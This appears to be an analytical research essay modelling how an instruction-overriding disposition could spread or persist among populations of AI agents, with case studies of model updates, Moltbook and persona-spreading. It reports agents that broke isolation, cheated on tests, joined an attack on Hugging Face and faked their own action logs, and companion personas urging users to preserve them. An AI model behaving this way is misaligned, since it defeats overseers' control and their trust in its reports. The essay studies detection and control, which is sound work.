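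AI populations, by contrast, grow and shrink as operators start sessions when there is work and stop them when it is done. The number of agents on the software service might double in the morning and halve by the evening. New agents start with the developer's default, which in this example is deference, and the developer can change that default or withdraw the whole model.

### The replacement model

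Let x be the share of all members that hold B (here, overriding), and suppose the rest hold A (deference). Contact changes x at the rate f·x·(1 − x), where f is B's spreading advantage, the same as the net conversion rate φ in the earlier equations.

Replacement also changes x. Every day a fraction ρ of the members ends and the same number of new ones starts. If overriding agents end as often as the others, the departures remove ρ·x from B's share. The arrivals add ρ·q, where q is the share of newcomers that hold B. Together these give

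x′ = f·x·(1 − x) − ρ·(x − q)

The last term pulls the population towards the mix among newcomers, and it pulls harder when members are short-lived.

If no newcomer overrides, q is zero and the equation reduces to the earlier SIS model, with ρ as the exit rate. A member lasts 1/ρ days on average, so the reproduction number is f/ρ. Overriding persists only if f is larger than ρ, and the share of members that override then settles at 1 − ρ/f.

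Suppose f is 0.02 a day, so that 100 overriding agents convert two others a day while overriding is rare. If agents last 200 days, ρ is 0.005, each overriding agent converts four others, and overriding settles at 75 percent. If equally persuasive agents last one day, ρ is 1 and each converts only 0.02 others. Overriding then dies out, dropping below 1 percent within five days even if it starts at 75 percent.

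When q is zero, a developer can remove overriding without finding the overriding agents. Replacing agents at random removes it as fast as resetting only the overriding ones at the same rate, because replacing one deferring agent with another changes nothing. Shutting agents down at random without replacing them doesn't change the overriding share, even if an operator switches off half of them.

When some newcomers do override, overriding can't die out. These are the levels at which it settles with f at 0.02:

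| Newcomers that override (q) | Agents last 200 days | Agents last one day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 0% |
| 1% | 75.3% | 1.02% |
| 50% | 89% | 50.5% |

Contagion has little effect among agents that last a day, raising the overriding share from 1 percent to 1.02 percent. It matters far more than the default does among agents that last 200 days, unless the default is close to an even split.

Contagion can still occur among short-lived agents. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, one encounter was often enough to convert an agent. An agent on a busy forum could have several such encounters in an hour, which would make f larger than ρ even for one-hour sessions.

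The equation also works for a growing population if ρ includes all newcomers, even those that replace nobody. Suppose a company doubles its number of agents every 30 days and never shuts any down. Newcomers arrive at a rate of 2.3 percent of the population a day, which is more than f, so the overriding share falls. But the number of overriding agents doubles about every 35 days while they are rare. A developer who tracked only the share would think that the number was falling too.

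Vitanov and colleagues found a related effect, which they call inertial growth, in their model of a growing country. An ideology that loses followers at first can gain them later, because population growth keeps adding people it can convert.

### Dispositions that survive a restart

Lasting memory lowers the effective replacement rate. Let h be the probability that a new session inherits the disposition of the one it replaces, like the inheritance probability in the family trees of models. If other newcomers defer, q equals h·x, and the equation becomes

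x′ = f·x·(1 − x) − ρ·(1 − h)·x

With one-day sessions and f at 0.02, overriding persists only if h is above 98 percent. It settles at half the population when h is 99 percent, and at 75 percent when h is 99.5 percent, the same share as if the agents lasted 200 days.

Such values are plausible. Some of the inherited goals that Das and colleagues tested had barely faded after 100 sessions. If 90 percent of the effect survived 100 sessions, about 99.9 percent survived each one. An operator who regularly deleted the agents' notes could lower the share that survives each session to any level.

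Many populations will contain both kinds of agent. Suppose that 30 percent of agents keep their memory and hold a disposition for 200 days on average, that the other 70 percent last one day, and that all of them mix evenly. The average lifetime is then about 61 days, which gives a reproduction number of 0.02 × 61, or about 1.2, so overriding persists. It settles at about 5 percent of the population, almost entirely among the agents with lasting memory. Calculating from the average replacement rate, about 0.7 a day, would wrongly predict that overriding dies out. A minority of long-lived agents can sustain a disposition that the others lose every day, so a developer needs to know how lifetimes vary.

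Learned behaviour can survive a change of weights. *Heirloom* (2026) describes a way to carry a phone's personalisation over to a new base model. Before the upgrade, the phone stores the old personal model's answers to a set of prompts. It then trains a small add-on to the new model to reproduce those answers. The method is meant to preserve a user's preferences, but it might also preserve an unwanted disposition that shows in the answers.

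### Changing every copy at once

The replacement model assumes that existing members change only through contact or by being replaced, but a developer can also change them directly. A central update alters the weights, the system prompt or a setting for every copy that uses it, so x can jump from near zero to near one without any contact between agents. If the update applies only to new sessions, x moves to the new default at rate ρ. It completes 95 percent of that move in three days if sessions last one day, and in about 600 days if agents last 200 days.

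The best-documented case is an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, too flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

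ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so the change affected many conversations. To explain a rise from 1 to 99 percent in one day, a contagion model would need an f of about 9 a day, meaning that each flattering copy converted nine others. Three days later, it would need an equally large f in the opposite direction.

Conversations may still have influenced the update, but only through OpenAI's training. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of earlier replies, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it.

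The rollback also shows that developers have a form of control that no one has over an electorate. A developer who restores old weights avoids the hysteresis that Banerjee and Moghaddas found, because the whole population returns to its earlier state in one step. But restoring the weights doesn't erase what agents have already written in memory files or on forums, and those texts could start a new round of contagion.

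### Staggered changes and a returning habit

Central updates don't always produce a sudden jump. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reported that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reports to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April |
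| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

None of these changed the model's weights. Each affected a different group of sessions on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The company at first found this hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. These faults affected the quality of the work rather than values, but an instruction or setting that affected deference could reach agents in the same way.

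After the first change, users could switch back to the higher setting, and Anthropic added several notices to remind them, but most kept the new default. In the replacement model, q therefore largely determines x even when every user is free to choose.

However, a developer may not know what its default contains. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

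OpenAI found that its training had rewarded goblin metaphors in the Nerdy personality, and that they had spread to responses that didn't use that personality. Mentions fell when the company retired the personality in mid-March 2026. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy option but had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI then added an instruction against them to its programming agent, Codex. Goblin metaphors therefore became more and less common with OpenAI's releases, although the company had never intended to spread them.

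### The retirement of GPT-4o

Retiring a model is the most drastic kind of replacement because it removes a set of weights from the whole service. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 641 days between GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and its retirement from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, including 451 days as the default model. Other models have been retired sooner. GPT-5.1, which was in use by November 2025, left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

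When OpenAI retired models, it moved existing conversations to newer ones, so each conversation kept its history but continued with different weights. A persona might survive this change if it came from the conversation, but would disappear if it came from the old weights.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o once before, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days because users protested. When it announced the final retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That could be about 100,000 people, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

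The petition *Save GPT-4o* argues that the 0.1 percent figure understates demand, because free users had no access to the model and ChatGPT often switched paying users to GPT-5 versions automatically. Wu confirms part of this, reporting that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT acknowledged that the system could change models in the middle of a sensitive conversation. The figure therefore reflects what OpenAI made available as well as what users preferred, but it still shows how quickly a former default can become rare.

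Some users tried to preserve GPT-4o's persona elsewhere, and many were emotionally attached to it. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts, about 27 percent of the posts expressed a personal bond with the model, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a similar reaction beyond GPT-4o, reporting on a study in which some users grieved when an AI companion's personality changed.

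*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users who see their companion as separate from the model that runs it. They try to move its "essence" to another platform with character descriptions, chat logs, prompts and saved memories. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) had moved companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini and other models, including one that ran on the user's own computer. One participant said the companion on Grok "still says all the same things", though perhaps less poetically.

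Other users reported worse copies. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of users in China during a change in regulation, found that the same prompt could produce unfamiliar behaviour on a different model. Some users felt their companion had returned after a move, while another found its changed manner distressing. In a forum post titled *GPT4o*, a user who had built an app with permanent memory wrote that the loss of the model made continuity impossible. The inheritance probability h therefore seems to depend on the new model as well as the files. These are users' impressions, and the studies did not test whether the copies behaved like the originals.

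Users could also reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface for outside programs, which kept some versions of the model. But Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI withdrew the API version that was updated to match ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so users who switched to it got an earlier GPT-4o than the one retired from ChatGPT.

A user who moves a companion from ChatGPT to Grok makes at most one new copy for each old one, so the reproduction number is at most 1 and the persona doesn't become more common. For the persona to spread, other people need copies too, for example through persona prompts that users post publicly. Some participants in *Large Language Lovers* said that their companions had urged them to make the move, expressing panic or a fear of disappearing. An agent can thus encourage its own copying without meeting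 another agent, which the ideology model doesn't include.

Most of the campaign for GPT-4o, though, seems to have been aimed at getting OpenAI to keep the original, and the restoration in August 2025 had shown that this could work. In the replacement model, the campaigners were trying to change q. Of the 57,419 posts that Wu could classify, only 2.3 percent were mainly about alternatives or ways of moving. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28 percent said that nothing else was equivalent.

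### Central updates as mass media

The mass-media term in Vitanov and colleagues' model is the closest thing to a central update in models of human opinion. It represents the media converting a fixed fraction of an ideology's non-followers in each unit of time, regardless of how many followers it already has. In their example, the media convert 3 percent of non-followers in each unit of time and 2 percent of followers leave, so the ideology settles at 60 percent of the population.

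The replacement term has the same form. It can be rewritten as

−ρ·(x − q) = ρ·q·(1 − x) − ρ·(1 − q)·x

The first part converts a fixed fraction of A's adherents to B, and the second converts a fixed fraction of B's adherents to A. With ρ at 0.05 and q at 0.6, these fractions are 3 and 2 percent, the same as in the media example. An existing opinion model can therefore describe the steady turnover of AI agents.

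When the media support both ideologies, this term also prevents either from eliminating the other, because it keeps supplying new followers to both. In another of Vitanov and colleagues' examples, two ideologies with equal media support would each reach 67 percent of the population alone but settle at 40 percent each when they compete. Likewise, if two developers kept releasing agents with opposite defaults, both dispositions would persist, even if one spread better by contact.

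A sudden update fits less well, because a constant media rate produces a gradual change, whereas OpenAI's update reached everyone in about a day and then stopped. To convert 99 percent of a population in one day, the rate would have to jump to about 4.6 a day and then return to zero. Vitanov and colleagues let the rates in their later model vary over time, so the balance point moves and the population follows it without necessarily reaching it. This describes an AI population between releases fairly well, but the modeller must supply the schedule of changes, because the equations can't predict when a developer will issue an update.

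With a media term, the framework can therefore describe these populations, but whether contagion is important in them depends on how much spread can occur before the next central change. Suppose again that f is 0.02 a day and agents last 200 days, and that overriding starts at 0.1 percent. Overriding would reach only 0.6 percent after four months, roughly GPT-5.1's time in ChatGPT, and about 40 percent after 451 days, GPT-4o's time as the default. If each new release also cleared the agents' files, frequent releases would keep overriding rare, and contagion would only slightly alter the effect of the developer's choices.

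With an f of 0.2 a day, overriding would become common within about five weeks, before most releases could stop it. Nobody appears to have measured f among deployed agents, so it isn't clear which case is closer to reality. For ordinary chat sessions, which are short and rarely involve other agents, the developer's default almost certainly matters more than contagion. Developers also make frequent central changes to chat models. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record a change to the style of GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, three days before the retirement of GPT-4o. Contagion is most likely among agents that keep their files through such changes and regularly read what other agents write.

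Customers can slow a central change but not stop it. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that business and university workspaces move to the newest models automatically but can keep some older ones for a limited time. This spreads the replacement over weeks or months, and the developer decides when it ends.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer loses that last kind of control when it publishes a model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, whatever the developer does next. *Save GPT-4o* asks OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights under a non-commercial licence so that the public could preserve the model. The same permanence would be a problem if the disposition in question were overriding.

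Suppose a developer discovers that its open model overrides instructions and publishes a corrected version. If the people running the old version replace it at a rate of 0.2 percent a day, half the old copies are still running after almost a year, and 23 percent after two years. By contrast, OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours. Companies that host open models for others could replace their copies just as quickly, but the developer can't force them to.

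New copies of the old version can also keep appearing. If a tenth of newly installed agents still use it, because it is cheaper to run or already built into other software, q is 0.1 and the overriding share levels off at 10 percent even if no agent influences another. Models fine-tuned from the old version may also inherit the disposition.

Slow replacement also makes contagion easier. At a ρ of 0.002 a day, an f of 0.02 is ten times the minimum for overriding to persist, and overriding would settle at 90 percent even if no newcomers were overriding. But contagion requires agents to meet. A model that runs on one person's computer and talks only to its owner has an f of zero, and it keeps its disposition until the owner replaces it.

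## Telling contagion from a common cause

A thousand copies of an open model on separate personal computers can all override their instructions without any contact, because they run on the same weights. If the same copies worked on a forum, they would behave the same way, and most would have read posts by agents that were already overriding instructions before they began to do so themselves. An observer could easily conclude that the behavior had spread through the posts.

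The right remedy depends on the cause. Keeping agents apart stops contagion but does not change a disposition in the weights. If the agents share a prompt that encourages overriding, the operator has to edit the prompt. If people copy the behaviour from one system to another, monitoring messages between agents will not detect it.

### Why observation rarely settles it

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) describes the same problem among people. Two friends, Ian and Joey, both jump off a bridge. Ian may have followed Joey's example. Or a taste for thrills may have led them both to jump, and also to love roller coasters, which is how they became friends. Or the bridge may be collapsing. Restraining Joey would help stop Ian from jumping only if Joey influences Ian.

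Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if the shared trait is unrecorded, data on who knows whom and who did what cannot separate homophily from contagion without strong further assumptions. If Ian and Joey became friends because they share a taste for thrills, Joey's past behaviour is evidence of Ian's taste as well as his own. Ian's taste affects what Ian does next, so Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's later behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him. Adjusting for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't solve this, because it reveals his taste only partly.

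Looking at one-way friendships doesn't reliably separate contagion from a common cause, though some researchers had hoped it would. They reasoned that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who had a hidden trait and didn't influence each other. The estimated effects still differed by direction, and the difference had the same sign in about 77 percent of runs, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

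Contagion can also look like the effect of a trait. In another of their simulations, people started with random choices and copied their friends, most of whom shared an irrelevant trait with them. The trait soon predicted the choice, and later in the same run the association reversed. Similarly, if agents mostly meet others that run on the same model, overriding could spread by contact and still end up concentrated in one model family, as if it came from the weights.

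Connected people also tend to share surroundings, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats as a separate source of error. For AI agents, those surroundings include the system prompt, the task and the latest update.

The possible causes lead to different predictions:

| Cause of the similarity | Timing | Exposure to other agents | Model family |
|---|---|---|---|
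| Agents influence each other | Agents change after contact | Raises adoption among otherwise identical agents | Can cross between susceptible families |
| Shared weights or training data | Starts with a release, or when a task triggers it | No effect among identical agents | Follows the family, or similar training text |
| Similar prompts or tasks | Follows a change of prompt or task | No effect among agents with the same prompt and task | Can cross families |
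| People carry the behaviour | Follows people's posts and edits | Matters less than what users have seen | Crosses families where users take it |
| Similar agents gather in one place | Agents behave this way before they arrive | Comes after the behaviour | Depends on which agents gather |

Shalizi and Thomas show that the problem disappears if researchers record enough of the hidden trait, which is rarely possible with people. But a company that runs AI agents can see their weights, prompts and tools, and it can start a copy of an agent and keep it away from the others. Outside observers usually can't do either.

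### An epidemic curve without contagion

Suppose 1,000 agents with the same weights start work at the same time. In any hour, each has a 50 percent chance of meeting a restriction. Because of its training, each agent starts to override at the fifth restriction it meets and continues from then on. No agent influences another. The table compares the overriding share with a contagion model in which each overriding agent initially converts others at a rate of 0.55 an hour:

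| Hours since the start | Shared weights, no influence | Contagion model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 10% |
| 7 | 23% | 25% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 73% | 75% |
| 13 | 87% | 90% |
| 15 | 94% | 96% |

After the first few hours, the curves stay within about three points of each other at the times shown. With a little noise in the data, an analyst could report a conversion rate of 0.55 for a population whose true rate is zero.

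Data on exposure can make the error worse. Suppose each agent also reads posts by ten randomly chosen agents, and these posts have no effect on it. About 86 percent of agents will have read an overriding agent's posts before they start to override. Across the whole period, agents that have read such posts start to override at a rate of 22 percent an hour, compared with 2.3 percent for those that haven't. This difference arises only because exposure and overriding both become more common over time. Comparing agents within the same hour removes the difference.

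That correction fails when agents mostly read others like themselves (homophily). Suppose the example also includes 1,000 agents that run on a second model and never override, and each agent reads nine others on its own model and one on the other. In the ninth hour, about 14 percent of the exposed agents that were still deferring start to override, compared with 0.4 percent of the unexposed ones. This gap arises because most of the exposed agents run on the first model and nearly all the unexposed ones run on the second. An analyst who knew which model each agent used could compare agents on the same model and find no effect of exposure.

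### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Within days, accounts there were discussing their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and joining the mock religion Crustafarianism.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how much of this might have come from people. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 per account. The news site 404 Media found that people could also post directly as any agent. If one owner gives 88 agents the same prompt and all of them take up a religion, a contagion model might count 87 of them as converted by other agents, when one person's decision caused all 88 conversions.

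Li tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents normally wake at scheduled intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while instructions from its owner would make its posts less regular. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Scores below 0.5 suggested an autonomous agent, and scores above 1 suggested a human was prompting it. Of the 7,807 accounts with enough posts, about 27 percent scored below 0.5, 37 percent scored above 1 and 37 percent fell in between.

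Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had attracted wide attention. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Three posted at irregular times, including the first to post about Crustafarianism. One fell in between, and two had posted too little to classify.

The middle range probably contains many autonomous agents. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only half the time, at random, would score about 0.7. Random skipping can't produce a score above 1, so something else must explain the irregular founders, plausibly human prompting. Scott Alexander reports in *Moltbook: After the First Weekend* that the owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism said it happened "while I slept", but Alexander suspects that people helped to keep it going.

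A human founder wouldn't rule out contagion among the agents that followed. Li notes that on average 91 percent of the content on the six themes appeared in top-level posts rather than in replies, and interprets this as broadcasting. But agents that read a post and then wrote their own would produce the same pattern. Li also estimates that human influence halves every 0.65 steps down a chain of replies. That estimate is based on message length, so it mainly shows that replies are shorter than posts. Length fell from about 110 words to about 20 within two steps, whether or not a human-prompted account started the thread.

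Studies of Moltbook can still establish who wrote what, where and when, and whether individual accounts changed. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used records of about 179,000 agents over 100 days and examined 42 communities in detail. The communities' vocabularies grew further apart. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 communities and less alike in eight. Yet long-standing members didn't converge in how they wrote. Newcomers already wrote like the communities they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer.

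A community can become more uniform without any member changing its values. If deferring agents gradually left a forum and overriding agents joined, the overriding share would rise even if the conversion rate were zero.

Other findings suggest some influence between agents. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents converged on the norms of their communities and that early hostile posts increased conflict in later replies. But a provocative topic could cause both the early hostility and the later conflict. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) warns that reply links show association in conversation, not causal intent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that individual agents changed little despite extensive interaction. This may be compatible with *MoltNet*'s findings, because an agent can give a hostile reply to a hostile post without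 becoming more hostile in general.

Unusual content is better evidence of influence. Alexander describes an agent, Eudaemon_0, that made the Islamic concept of ikhlas central to its philosophy. It had apparently picked up the idea from AI-Noon, an agent whose owner uses it for prayer time reminders. Eudaemon_0 said it had learned more in a private conversation with that agent. Alexander saw no other agent do anything similar. Shared weights could easily lead many agents to discuss consciousness, but they are less likely to explain why one agent adopted a rare concept soon after reading about it. A human owner could still have intervened.

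### Personas that people pass on

Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes a case in which people clearly carried text between systems. Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found many users who believed they had awakened a persona in their chatbot. These "spiral personas" wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Users posted short prompts, called seeds, meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. They also shared longer files, called spores, that preserved a particular persona, and they moved personas to other companies' models.

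Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the right kind of persona. So the behaviour can pass from one conversation to another, with a person copying the text at each step.

The timing and the model involved also point to a common cause. Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, then a surge at the start of April, shortly after an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. Nearly all the cases began with GPT-4o, although other models could keep a persona going. New activity declined in August, when OpenAI temporarily removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts, which suggests that they hadn't knowingly copied those ideas.

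Contagion and a common cause may both have been at work. *Persona Parasitology* compares the personas to prions, misfolded proteins that can arise spontaneously and then make other proteins misfold. A contagion model would then need one term for personas that arise from the weights and another for those that spread through seeds. A count of cases over time can't show how large each term is.

The essay also predicts that if the personas are evolving to spread better, distinct variants should appear by late 2026, some suited to private relationships and others to public posting. If the phenomenon still looks uniform by then, that would be evidence against strong selection.

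Many of the personas Lopez described used the word "ache", apparently for the lack of continuity between chats. Lopez thought this might be a sign of sentience, but left open whether the personas had arrived at the word independently or copied it. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a pseudonymous essay, argues that the models' shared use of the word isn't independent evidence, because they learned from largely the same text. Models trained after the surge may also have learned from posts about the personas. The essay proposes asking neutral questions of models from before the surge, and training two models that differ only in whether their data includes those posts.

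A commenter on Lopez's post objected that Lopez says too little about why people spread these texts. People who believe they are helping a sentient being have a good reason to post on its behalf. The recruitment rate would then depend on users' beliefs as well as on the persona. Lopez's sample can't measure that rate, because it consists mostly of people who posted about their personas. Someone who tried a seed and lost interest would rarely appear in it.

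### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, a report published with their release, described pairs of Claude models whose conversations converged on spiritual themes. Lopez considers this the same phenomenon as the spiral personas.

Separate pairs of Claude copies don't exchange messages, so contact between pairs can't explain why they converge. The natural explanation is their shared weights. Conversation within a pair may still be necessary, since each copy's replies become part of the other's context and can push it further in the same direction. But the two-ideology equations describe an adherent converting a non-adherent, and here neither copy needs to start as an adherent. Pairing Claude with a different model, or with fixed neutral replies, would show how much the result depends on having two copies of the same model.

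### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the incident for the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that included many impossible tasks. Within a week they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly to find ways to cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

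Agents joined the attack quickly after exposure. About 20 percent of those on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way to gain access. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined soon after.

Contact was clearly a cause of the attack. The agents used information that others had posted, and hundreds of isolated agents would have been very unlikely to carry out the same attack independently. It is less clear that contact changed their dispositions. Many agents were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board, so the exposed agents were probably more inclined to cheat than the rest to begin with. The agents also had the same kind of task, and about 95 percent ran on the same research model. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the data cover only those that used the board, so there is no unexposed group for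 comparison.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that shared goals mattered more than persuasion. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak. By that classification, 97 were interested in how the test was scored and 21 wanted to help peers or the group. Still, the behaviour of others influenced some agents. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part.

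An analyst who fitted a contagion model to the participation curve alone might also mistake the fall in activity for a high exit rate. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs.

Detailed logs allowed the investigators to distinguish copying from independent invention in one case. An agent set up a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created its own because the main page had become too crowded, and treated this as a new idea in its reasoning. Some hours after that, a third agent inspected an existing mailbox and wrote that it would use "this new convention". Counting mailboxes would not have revealed this difference between the second and third agents. But in about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded results of their own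 actions, so a test of contagion needs records that the agents can't change.

### A test that could separate the explanations

A developer could run such a test on the two dispositions in the opening example. The developer would give agents running on two unrelated models the same prompt and tasks, and measure how often each agent overrides when working alone. Some agents, chosen at random, would then read posts by overriding agents, while the others would remain isolated. Random assignment prevents agents that already tend to override from choosing to read those posts. An automatic log would record every post each agent reads, and nobody could edit the agents' prompts or pass text between them.

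With made-up figures, the possible results look like this, in percent of agents that override:

| Cause of overriding | Model 1, no contact | Model 1, exposed | Model 2, no contact | Model 2, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Model 1's weights | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| The shared task | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Contact, with only model 1 susceptible | 5 | 30 | 5 | 5 |

The last row shows why the test needs both a second model and a control without contact. An observer who saw only the exposed agents could not tell this result from an effect of model 1's weights.

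Another group could read the same practical information without learning that other agents override. If this group overrode as often as the exposed group, the information would explain the change. The OpenAI case lacked this comparison, since agents learned at about the same time that an attack was possible and that others had joined it.

If exposed agents can also talk to each other, the developer should assign whole groups to each condition and keep the groups apart. Agents within a group influence each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent agents. For example, 300 agents in 15 groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group, provide about as much information as 100 independent agents. That might not be enough to detect a rise in overriding from 5 to 10 percent. Adding more groups would help more than adding agents to each group.

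A platform could also look for contagion without running an experiment. On Moltbook, Li found that 86 percent of first contacts between agents came through new posts in the feed. What an agent sees in the feed depends partly on when it wakes, and that timing is close to random. The platform could compare agents with the same model and prompt, in the same community, that woke just before and just after a particular post disappeared from the feed. It would need a record of what each agent read as well as what it wrote.
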